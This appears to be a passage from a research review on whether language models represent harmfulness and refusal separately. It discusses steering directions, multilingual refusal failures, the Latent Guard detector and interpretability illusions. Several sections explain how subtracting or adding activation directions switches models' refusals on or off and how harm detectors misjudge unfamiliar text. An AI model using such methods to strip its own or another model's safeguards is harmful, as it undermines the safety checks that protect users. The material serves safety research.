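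The refusal direction's failure to change the answers is less convincing, because a refusal might also use the word "No". In reply to a reader of the LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this task is the rate of "No" answers. The refusal direction may push the model towards "No" whatever the question is. Subtracting it from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", even though this should not have made the requests more harmful.

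In both rows of the table, this push favours the answer that the model was already giving, so it could hide a real change in the assessment. Suppose the model answers "Certainly" when an internal total is above zero, and a harmless request starts at −1. If the refusal direction raises the harm assessment by 2 but also pushes towards "No" by 3, the total falls to −2, and the model still answers "No" although its assessment has changed. The researchers could avoid this by having the model answer with neutral labels, such as A and B.

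The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including those in the template. When they limited the refusal direction to the request, it had almost no effect on Qwen2's answers. This suggests that the refusal direction doesn't represent an assessment of harm at those tokens, though it may have been added in the wrong place to affect the answers.

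Reblitz-Richardson repeated the task on newer models. Steering along a harmfulness direction changed 33 percent of answers in Qwen2.5 14B and, at first, 23 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. In a second test on Llama, with matched steering strengths and a random direction for comparison, it changed no answers, though it shifted the model towards "safe". The evidence for an effect on two outputs is therefore stronger in the Qwen models than in Llama.

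### Different directions for different harms

To look for differences between kinds of harm, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in CATQA, the dataset Yeo and colleagues used for their feature experiments.

In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other risk categories. The same comparison for refusal directions gave an average of 0.89. The researchers conclude that the model represents harm differently for different risks but represents refusal in much the same way for all of them.

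A cosine of 0.6 doesn't necessarily show that the harms have a lot in common, because directions for unrelated topics can have a cosine of 0.5 if they share a harmless comparison set, as in network C. The paper doesn't say explicitly whether the categories shared one, but they probably did, because it reports following the earlier procedure, which used a single harmless average.

We can estimate how much this matters by adding a shared harm component to network C. Suppose each category's direction consists of a shared part of length a, a category-specific part of length 1, and the harmless topic subtracted, also of length 1. If these parts are all at right angles, the cosine between two categories is

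> cosine = (a² + 1) / (a² + 2)

With no shared harm component, a is 0 and the cosine is 0.5. A cosine of 0.6 gives a² = 0.5, so the shared component accounts for 0.5 of a total squared length of 2.5, or 20 percent. For the refusal directions, a cosine of 0.89 gives a² of about 7.1, so the shared component accounts for 78 percent of the squared length. If we had assumed that harmless prompts have no topic, as in networks A and B, a cosine of 0.6 would have implied a share of 60 percent.

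The true baseline could be higher or lower than 0.5. If the harmless requests cover many unrelated topics, those topics partly cancel in the average, which lowers the baseline. But any difference in style between the CATQA questions and the harmless requests would appear in every category's direction and raise the baseline. Researchers could measure the baseline by computing directions for harmless topics, such as cooking and sport, against the same comparison set. Without that measurement, 0.6 is very weak evidence of a common assessment of harm.

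The difference between 0.6 and 0.89 is more reliable, because both figures presumably come from the same requests. It shows that the categories become more alike between the end of the request and the end of the template. Separate detectors that converge on a refusal signal would produce this change, but network A would too if it represented both harm and topic at the first position and dropped the topic by the second.

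An intervention is more useful here. The researchers asked Qwen2 the reply-inversion question about requests involving hate, harassment and violence, and subtracted different harmfulness directions. If the intervention works, the model answers "No", as if the request were harmless.

| Harmfulness direction subtracted | "No" answers at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
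| Adult content | 100% |
| Average of all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

In network A, any category's direction should succeed. A hate request might be at (1, 1, 0, 0), where the first number is the shared assessment. Subtracting an unrelated harm's direction, (1, 0, 1, 0), leaves (0, 1, −1, 0), so the assessment falls to 0. The average direction should also succeed because it contains the whole shared assessment.

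In a patchwork whose detectors output zero for negative inputs, only subtracting a category's own direction should work completely. Subtracting an unrelated category's direction leaves the hate detector at 1, and subtracting the average of three categories' directions lowers it only to ⅔. The actual results follow the predicted order, with the hate direction working best, then the average, then the political campaigning direction.

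However, the result for adult content doesn't fit a model with a completely separate detector for each category. The researchers suggest that Qwen2 may represent these two kinds of harm similarly. The model may therefore make a few assessments, each covering a family of harms, which would place it between a single evaluator and a strict patchwork of many narrow detectors.

A shared evaluator could produce some of these differences if political campaigning requests are only mildly harmful. Yeo and colleagues left out that category because the models they studied refused too few of its requests. If the political direction contained only 0.3 of the shared assessment, subtracting it from a hate request would leave 0.7, and the model might still answer "Certainly".

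Mild categories would also weaken the average direction, but its result is still harder to explain with a shared evaluator than the political direction's, because averaging should preserve what all the categories have in common. A fairer test would first scale each direction to have the same effect on its own category. It would also test requests from every category, since these four figures all concern one kind of request in one model.

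The category directions were more alike in Llama 2 than in Qwen2 or Llama 3. The researchers suggest that more capable models may distinguish harms more finely. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if the researchers are right, results from older models may overstate how unified the representation of harm is in newer ones.

### A harm detector on unfamiliar text

The researchers also used the harmfulness score as a detector, which they call *Latent Guard*. They computed the harmful and harmless averages from 100 examples of each, then labelled each new request by whichever average it was closer to across the layers. The detector correctly identified 94 percent of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, 59 percent of those Llama 3 had answered and 55 percent of those Qwen2 had answered. Llama Guard 3, Meta's dedicated safety classifier, did worse on the Llama 2 and Llama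 3 requests and slightly better on the Qwen2 requests.

The detector did much worse on some unfamiliar data. The researchers tested it on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which covers eight categories such as self-harm and harassment, and on ToxicChat, a dataset of user conversations.

| Detector | OpenAI collection: harmful texts detected, by category | Same test after adding harmful examples from the collection | ToxicChat: unsafe texts detected | ToxicChat: safe texts labelled correctly |
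|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, Llama 2 | 80–94% | 81–100% | 73% | 35% |
| Latent Guard, Llama 3 | 25–53% | 83–96% | 32% | 84% |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 | 20–51% | 83–95% | 34% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50–94% | Not applicable | 47% | 93% |

The researchers attribute the low figures to differences between the training and test data. They think Llama 2 did better because its harm directions are more alike across categories, which would make unfamiliar harms easier to recognise. That similarity would be evidence for a more unified assessment of harm in that model.

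But the ToxicChat results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the detector may label most unfamiliar text harmful. With Llama 2, it labelled almost two-thirds of the safe texts harmful. The average of its accuracy on safe texts and its accuracy on unsafe texts was 54 percent, slightly below the 57 and 58 percent for Qwen2 and Llama 3. Its high scores on the OpenAI collection could have the same cause, because they were measured only on harmful texts.

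The large improvement after adding examples is ambiguous for the same reason. The new examples may have helped the detector recognise more kinds of harm, or they may have moved the harmful average towards the style of the collection. Many texts in the collection are not clear requests. One, for example, is a hostile comment about atheists. If style explains the improvement, the detector would also start labelling harmless texts from the collection as harmful.

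The poor results on unfamiliar data are only modest evidence against a shared evaluator. As with the probes tested on moral dilemmas, the scores may have shifted past a fixed cut-off while harmful texts still scored higher than harmless ones from the same source.

### The same harm in different languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) also depends centrally on a shift in scores. Chat models often answer harmful requests in Yoruba or Khmer that they would refuse in English. They may fail to recognise the harm in those languages, or they may recognise it and still not refuse.

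The researchers tested three models on the same prompts in 23 languages, which they grouped by how much web text exists in each. The ten high-resource languages included English, Chinese and Polish, and the six low-resource ones included Swahili, Amharic and Burmese. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in the low-resource ones.

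Aziz and colleagues computed a direction from harmful and harmless prompts in the high-resource languages, then used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, including some where the model refused few harmful requests, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one more than 85 percent of the time. However, harmful prompts scored lower overall in the low-resource languages.

Some made-up scores illustrate how this could happen. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, harmful requests score about 8 and harmless ones about 1, while in Yoruba they score 4 and −2. The scores separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly within each language, but the model answers every harmful Yoruba request.

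Adding the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages generally needed more of it. To avoid making the model refuse everything, the researchers trained a small classifier to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. They set its cut-off using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language.

| Model | Harmful requests refused: high-resource languages | Harmful requests refused: low-resource languages | Harmful minus harmless refusal in low-resource languages: original | Harmful minus harmless refusal in low-resource languages: with steering |
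|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 60.1 points | 79.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 26.6 points | 41.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 15.3 points | 42.4 points |

With the direction added, the models still answered some harmful requests, and these failures seem to have more than one cause. The classifier had correctly labelled 68 percent of these requests harmful in Qwen, but only 6 percent in Gemma. The paper's title therefore describes Qwen's remaining failures better than Gemma's, which may have occurred partly because Gemma did not represent the harm clearly.

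The harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues report may be closer to a refusal direction. They measured it at the final token of the prompt, where *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* locates refusal, and at the layer where removing it most reduced refusal. The models might therefore have a weak refusal signal in Yoruba, rather than a clear harmfulness signal that doesn't lead to refusal. The harmful and harmless prompts were also not matched pairs, so differences in subject or style that survive translation could account for some of the separation between them.

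Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, separated the two signals further. They tested Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and Indian languages, on 100 harmful requests and a matched harmless version of each, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They took the harm direction from the prompt and the refusal direction from a later position, where they compared responses that refused with responses that complied.

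At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions for different Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. A shared set of harmless prompts can't explain this similarity, since each language had its own. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. This change grew much larger towards the end of the network.

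The harm direction nevertheless affected refusal. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at layer 10 throughout the response, the model refused 65 percent (interval 50 to 78 percent) of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, but only 4 percent of harmless requests. When they added a random direction of the same strength, the model refused about 13 percent of the harmful requests.

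Adding the harm direction during a single pass through the network raised the probability of a refusal, but the increase disappeared before the final layer. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the refusal develops as the model writes its response, including the reasoning before the answer.

The later processing differed more between languages. Sarvam-30B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of many small subnetworks called experts. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts at each layer whose use correlated most with harm. They measured the overlap between two lists as the share of all the listed experts that appear in both. The overlap between English and Indian languages averaged 0.43 at layer 11 but only 0.03 at the last layer, about what chance would give. A shared harm signal may reach refusal through different experts in different languages,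 which could explain why refusal is uneven.

A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same rise and fall in expert overlap. It also answered 28 percent of harmful requests in Indian languages, compared with 7 percent in English. This version doesn't write out its reasoning, so Kompella and Mahajan did not test whether its refusals develop during the response, and their account of that process rests on one model. They also relied mainly on another language model to label the responses and did not have people check a large number of the labels.

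Neither study shows that different harms share an assessment. Both compare the same mixture of harms in different languages, so separate detectors for each harm could produce the same results. Suppose a model has one detector for poison and another for defamation, and each responds to the meaning of a request in any language. If half the requests concern each harm, the average direction across the two detectors is (½, ½) in both English and Hindi, and the cosine between the averages is 1, even though the model has no general assessment of harm.

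One measurement from Sarvam-30B suggests that kinds of harm can remain distinct after the general harm signal has become language-specific. At the last layer, the experts that tracked the category of harm overlapped between languages about three times as much as expected by chance, while those that tracked harm in general did not. This is only a correlation with expert use, so it doesn't show that the categories affect whether the model refuses.

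A better test would vary the language and the kind of harm separately. For example, researchers could compute a direction from English poison requests and subtract it from the model's activations on Hindi poison requests and English defamation requests. If the model has detectors that work across languages but not across harms, subtracting the direction should weaken the assessment of only the Hindi poison requests. If it has a shared evaluator, the assessment of both should weaken.

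## Successful interventions that misidentify the mechanism

Suppose subtracting a poison direction weakened a model's assessment of defamation. This would support a shared evaluator only if the intervention worked through the process the model ordinarily uses. An intervention can also work through a route that no normal prompt activates. A failed intervention can mislead too, because another part of the network may have compensated for the change. Some methods of matching networks to hypotheses are so flexible that they could find a shared evaluator in a network that has learned nothing.

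### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how an interchange intervention along a single direction can mislead. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output by way of three hidden numbers:

> h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
>
> output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The number h₁ varies with the input but is *disconnected*, meaning it has no effect on the output. The number h₂ is *dormant*, meaning it would affect the output if it changed but is zero for every input.

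Now run the network on the input 1 and copy in values from a run on the input 5:

| What the researcher copies | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Position along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the sum of h₁ and h₂ has to rise from 1 to 5. The intervention can move the activation only along the diagonal, so it adds 2 to each. This raises h₂ from 0 to 2, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The diagonal seems to carry the input as well as h₃ does, although the network never uses it that way.

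The same effect could lead a researcher to find a shared evaluator that isn't there. Suppose that at some layer harmful requests are represented as (6, 0, 0) and harmless ones as (0, 0, 0). The first number tracks alarming vocabulary, and nothing later in the model uses it. Raising the second number would make the model refuse, and raising the third would make it call the request wrong, but both stay at zero on ordinary prompts because the model handles refusal and moral judgement elsewhere. If a researcher copies the component along (1, 1, 1) from a harmful request into a harmless one, the harmless request's representation becomes (2, 2, 2). The model then refuses and condemns the request, as if both responses depended on one assessment.

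Measuring two outputs doesn't prevent this error if the researcher searched for a direction that changes both. It is safer to choose the direction using refusal alone and then test whether it also changes moral judgement. A search using refusal alone might find (1, 1, 0), which gives (3, 3, 0) and leaves the judgement unchanged.

Difference-in-means directions are less likely to have this problem, because a dormant number has the same value on harmful and harmless prompts, so subtracting the means removes it. Wollschläger and colleagues found their refusal directions by optimisation, which doesn't include this subtraction.

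### The experiment on GPT-2 and the reply

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention components in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, which later components use to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 had seemed to contribute very little.

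The researchers used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction until swapping the activation along it produces the outputs a hypothesis predicts. They searched for the name-position signal in the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream just after it. In the table below, a 100 percent reduction would leave the model with no average preference between the two names.

| What the researchers replaced | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Predictions switched to the wrong name |
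|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Replacing the whole MLP activation, which should also have transferred any real signal, slightly strengthened the correct answer. The researchers could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so success with such a direction is weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

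Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. In the toy network, they split h₃ into connected and disconnected parts and copy only the connected part from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1. The output is 1.8 instead of 5, so this test would reject the only direction that carries the signal.

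That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length one, as the formula for patching along a direction requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes, but so does the misleading diagonal, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden numbers can make the diagonal the faithful direction.

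Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They think an intervention that switches 4.2 percent of predictions has failed to find anything, and they wouldn't have drawn a conclusion from it. Makelov and colleagues defend the small effect by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, and that three effects of this size together would change it. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which makes overfitting likely.

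The two groups agree more than their wording suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 search and also found the name-position signal in the residual stream (70 percent of predictions switched) and hardly any in the MLP (4 percent). A direction inside a component is therefore suspect as evidence for a shared evaluator when replacing the whole component has no effect. Most refusal experiments use the residual stream, where this illusion is less likely because everything earlier layers contribute at that token position must pass through it.

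### Hidden pathways in larger models

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless, or it can activate circuits that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could tell the difference. They planted hidden pathways in four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. By switching the pathways off, Liu and Chen could see which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

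DAS readily found the planted pathways. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", when these pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, they produced most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successful interventions. Checking whether the altered activation looked natural didn't help identify the misleading interventions. On the "he" or "she" task, two common distance measures did worse than guessing, because misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine interventions were.

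Liu and Chen got better results with a check further downstream. They forced later units to stay within the range of values they take in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. The check identified misleading successes well (AUROC 0.82 to 1.00) when the pathways used unusual values. It was much less reliable in the three larger models (0.39 to 0.70) when each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

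In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 30 percent did on a subject-verb agreement task, but only when the search had to avoid the direction an ordinary search would use. Misleading successes may therefore be rare unless researchers search hard for an effect, although this check can't detect pathways that stay within the normal range.

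Nobody seems to have applied this check to the refusal experiments that multiply features by −2 or −3, which are good candidates because they use unnatural values. Researchers could keep later units within the range they have when the model answers a request normally, and see whether suppressing the "harmful request" features still stops the refusal.

### Compensation after a removal

An intervention can also have no effect on a process that the model uses. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another layer often compensated. This compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and leads some networks to learn backups. They also found that late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the model's leading answer.

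Later research explains part of the effect without backup components. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Rushing and Nanda attributed some of it to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, making the remaining signals relatively larger when a component is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* adds that some of the apparent repair comes from components that always oppose the answer.

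For example, suppose several components together add 10 units in favour of refusing, and a counterweight subtracts 40 percent of the total, leaving 6. If a researcher removes a component that supplied 5 units, the counterweight subtracts only 2 and the result is 3. Refusal falls by only 3 units, so the component's contribution looks smaller than it was, even though nothing has switched on to replace it.

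Genuine backups also exist, and testing components one at a time can miss them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) revisited the name task in GPT-2 Small, for which earlier research had identified eight backup attention heads. When it scored each head by the effect of removing it from the intact model, a known backup outranked another head only 60 percent of the time. When it first removed the three main heads and scored the rest by how much the effect of removing each one had grown, this rose to 94 percent.

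In the debate about refusal, compensation mainly produces false negatives. A model might have a shared evaluator and still refuse after researchers remove it, because a few narrow detectors are enough to cause refusal. Researchers would then wrongly conclude that the evaluator played no part. This is a realistic concern because Prakash and colleagues found refusal features that stay inactive until others are suppressed.

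Backup mechanisms also weaken the evidence for an aggregator, because that evidence usually includes a null result. For example, Haiku still gave warnings with its "harmful request" group suppressed, but those warnings might normally depend on that group and have a backup that takes over when it is suppressed.

A useful second test is to add the state while the model processes a harmless request. If this changes the moral judgement but removing the state from a harmful request does not, a backup is a plausible explanation. Researchers can also remove the state together with the suspected backups. They should compare the result with removing an equal number of unrelated components, since removing enough of a model will stop almost any behaviour.

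### Maps that can fit any hypothesis

DAS belongs to the *causal abstraction* framework, whose general theory Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out. A researcher writes a simple algorithm, such as "assess harm, then refuse if the assessment is high", and an *alignment map* that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. If swapping a variable's value has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps where the two agree.

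The result depends on which maps the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
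- The algorithm's steps can be laid out in the same order as the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Because each input leaves a unique activation, an unrestricted map can recover both inputs in a swap, compute the output the algorithm would give after the swap, and select an activation that produces it. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

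Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. They used a version of the name task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights. It also matched, less accurately, the two smallest trained models, which had failed to learn the task. With linear maps, it approached a perfect match only as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task.

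The flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names missing from their training data. Sutter and colleagues therefore see generalisation as an important check. A map fitted to poison and fraud requests should likewise predict the effect of swapping in the harm variable from a defamation request.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly defends simpler maps by noting that researchers knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, so searching only linear maps may miss little. It also mentions a concern in neuroscience that even arbitrary linear maps are too permissive.

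*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join one concept's detector to another concept's output. Its example is an absurd rule under which a subject's gender determines whether its verb is plural. Suppose a model stores gender in one coordinate, which nothing uses, and grammatical number in a second, which controls the verb. "The man" might be at (−3, −1) and "the woman" at (3, −1), where a negative second coordinate gives the singular verb "is". Copying the position along the (1, 1) diagonal from "the woman" into "the man" gives (0, 2), and the model now writes "are".

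The number that controls the verb is active in ordinary use, unlike the dormant number in the earlier illusion. *Parasite Features* used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations and found such false variables in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A search for a variable shared by poison and defamation could make the same mistake by combining the model's record that a request concerns defamation with its poison detector. Swapping the combined variable would look like transfer between the two harms.

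Even without an error of this kind, a perfect score can be uninformative. Changing the position along the average harmful direction also switches refusal on and off in network B, the toy patchwork. Because the algorithm "assess harm, then refuse" outputs only refusal, it matches this network even though the network makes no general assessment of harm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network a variable is represented.

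### Controls for claims of a shared evaluator

The most common control compares a direction with random ones of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model. For example, Reblitz-Richardson's harmfulness direction in Llama 3.1 8B no longer changed any answers in the test that included this control.

A misleading direction found by optimisation will easily outperform random directions, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to anything the model uses. A more demanding comparison is a direction that separates two harmless topics, such as cooking and sport, scaled to the same length as the direction being tested.

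Researchers should also report results separately for each kind of harm. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that an intervention score is an average over whichever tests the researchers chose. A score of 90 percent could mean a supposed evaluator works fairly well for every harm, or it could mean the evaluator works perfectly for nine harms and not at all for defamation. The second result would be evidence against a fully shared evaluator.

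No single control rules out every error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing whether restoring a state restores the behaviour, removing it destroys the behaviour, the effect carries over to new examples, and changing unrelated states has no such effect.

| Control | Error it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions and harmless-topic directions of the same length | The effect comes from disturbing the model, whatever the direction | A specific effect through a route the model doesn't use |
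| Removing the direction's disconnected part, or replacing the whole component | The patching illusion | Cases where nobody knows which part later layers ignore |
| Keeping later units within their normal range | A pathway that ordinary prompts never activate | Unusual combinations of normal values |
| Removing suspected backups together | A real effect hidden by compensation | Backups that nobody suspected |
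| Testing harms left out of the search | A map that has memorised its examples | Separate detectors that have already converged on a refusal signal |
| Repeating the search on an untrained network, and with a rule known to be false | A map flexible enough to fit anything | False matches that arise only for the rule being tested |
| Choosing a direction using refusal, then measuring moral judgement | A search that joins two separate routes | Two separate processes that both respond to a request that now looks harmful |

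The harmfulness direction in Qwen2, which affected both refusals and answers about harm, avoids some of these errors because it was computed by averaging activations, not trained to change either output. The evidence is weakest in the test across types of harm, where the direction for political campaigning affected hateful requests much less than the direction for hate did. Researchers could test whether compensation contributed to that difference by subtracting the political direction and the part of the hate direction not shared with it, first separately and then together, and checking whether the combined effect is larger than the separate effects would predict.

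## What refusal reads compared with what moral judgement reads

If refusal and moral judgement depend on one internal assessment, changing that assessment should affect both. Reblitz-Richardson has come closest to testing this by swapping moral content between matched requests and measuring how far each output shifts. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, refusal seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm, and moral judgement on much wider moral content. That would count against a shared evaluator, but the measurements for the two outputs are less comparable than they appear, and other models gave different results.

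### How the experiment works

All the directions in the experiment are differences between averages.

| Direction | What the averages compare | Where the activations come from |
|---|---|---|
| Three moral directions | Morally loaded texts and neutral texts | Across the words of the text |
| Harm direction | Harmful and harmless requests | The end of the request |
| Refusal direction | Requests the model refuses and requests it answers | Just before the reply |
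| Judgement direction | Cases the model is about to approve of and cases it is about to disapprove of | Just before the reply |

Each moral direction comes from a different collection of texts: Moral Stories, Understanding Fables and ETHICS. In a typical pair of sentences, one describes a woman returning the extra change a cashier gave her by mistake, and the other describes her counting her change before she leaves. The experiment uses all three collections because a direction from only one might capture that collection's style. The three directions span a three-dimensional *moral subspace*.

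The requests also come in matched pairs. One asks for help embezzling from an employer, for example, and its twin asks for help managing the employer's money honestly. An interchange intervention copies content from one request's run into the other's. If it copies everything, the state just before the reply moves some distance along the refusal direction and some distance along the judgement direction. The experiment then repeats the swap using only the moral directions and calculates what share of the movement remains:

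> transfer = change from swapping the chosen directions ÷ change from swapping everything

In a first run with 23 pairs, swapping everything moved OLMo's state by 0.0833 along the refusal direction. Swapping only the moral subspace moved it by 0.0282, a transfer of 0.34, and swapping everything except the moral subspace moved it by 0.0636, a transfer of 0.76. The two transfers add up to slightly more than 1 because the effects aren't exactly additive. Swapping three random directions had almost no effect. These figures measure a change inside the model, which may be too small to change its reply.

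### Why comparing the directions is not enough

A simpler test, measuring the angle between the refusal and judgement directions, can't rule out a shared assessment of harm. The cosine is 0.10 in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5 7B, so the directions are close to perpendicular in the first two models. But a model about to refuse and one about to say "that's wrong" need to produce different words, so the directions could be perpendicular by this point in the prompt even if one assessment of harm feeds both outputs.

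We might instead check whether the refusal direction lies inside the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, shows why this check fails just before the reply. The activations there vary along surprisingly few dimensions, as measured by the *participation ratio*:

> participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² ÷ (sum of the squared variances)

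The ratio uses the variances along the activations' main axes of variation. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.7, because one axis dominates. Just before the reply, the ratio was between 8 and 15 in all four models tested. It was several times higher at the words of the request.

With so few dimensions available, unrelated directions overlap a good deal by chance. As a control, the OLMo test compared each moral direction with the other two. The overlap was between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions with the same pattern of variation as real activations. Because the test couldn't distinguish the overlap among moral directions from chance, it can't rule out that the refusal direction is moral too, so answering that question requires an intervention.

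### The results for OLMo 3

For the main result, Reblitz-Richardson used a larger set of up to 16 moral directions, ranked by how much of the variation in the differences between moral and neutral texts each captures. Here k is the number of directions swapped. The refusal figures below combine the original 23 pairs with 19 new ones.

| Directions swapped | Judgement transfer | Refusal transfer (95% interval) |
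|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| k = 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| k = 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| k = 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |
| Harm direction alone | Not given | 0.33 |

Judgement transfer keeps rising as the swap includes more moral directions, while refusal transfer stops rising after the third. The harm direction alone affects refusal at least as much as all 16 moral directions together. If one assessment of moral content controlled both outputs, adding directions that affect judgement should also affect refusal. The results suggest instead that refusal depends on harm and little else in the moral content.

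This pattern would fit an aggregator or a patchwork of detectors equally well, because the pairs mix different kinds of harm and the results don't separate them. We can't tell from these figures whether embezzlement and poison affect refusal through the same part of the harm direction.

The harm direction's transfer of 0.33 means that about two-thirds of the effect on refusal comes from other differences between the paired requests, such as their wording, their topic or signals for particular harms. The claim that refusal in OLMo "reads" harm is therefore too strong if it means that refusal depends mainly on harm as this direction measures it.

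OLMo's training history is consistent with a separate refusal signal. Ai2 publishes intermediate versions of the model, so researchers can follow a direction through training. The moral subspace's cosine with its final pretrained form was already 0.87 after 1,000 steps and reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction in the finished chat model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the base model, though this was still about twice the value for random directions.

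Fine-tuning seems to have built most of the refusal signal, as Lindsey and colleagues suggested for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But it might have done so by connecting an existing assessment of harm to a new output direction, so the low cosine is weak evidence about where the refusal signal gets its input.

### Different pairs for the two outputs

According to an appendix, the judgement figures in the paper's table come from a separate set of pairs, called compositional twins. This is why judgement transfer is identical for the original 23 pairs, the 19 new ones and the combined set. The main text, however, describes refusal and judgement as measured on the same swaps.

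Transfer depends on how the paired texts differ as well as on what the output uses. Suppose refusal and judgement both depend on a single assessment, equal to m + n, where m comes from the 16 moral directions and n comes from everything else. If two texts differ by 2 in m and 1 in n, swapping the moral directions would transfer 2/3 (0.67) of the change in judgement. If two requests differ by 1 in m and 3 in n, the same swap would transfer only 1/4 (0.25) of the change in refusal. These results would be very close to the real figures, even though both outputs used the same assessment.

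The flat refusal curve has a similar explanation. The differences between the paired requests might lie mostly in the first three moral directions, while those between the compositional pairs are spread over all 16. Measuring both outputs on both sets of pairs would be an easy way to check.

Even without this problem, the difference between the outputs is uncertain. For the moral subspace as a whole, judgement transfer exceeded refusal transfer by 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The paper gives no interval for the larger gap at k = 16 and relies instead on the refusal curve levelling off in both sets of pairs, but the 19 new pairs were inconclusive by themselves. The paper estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to settle the question.

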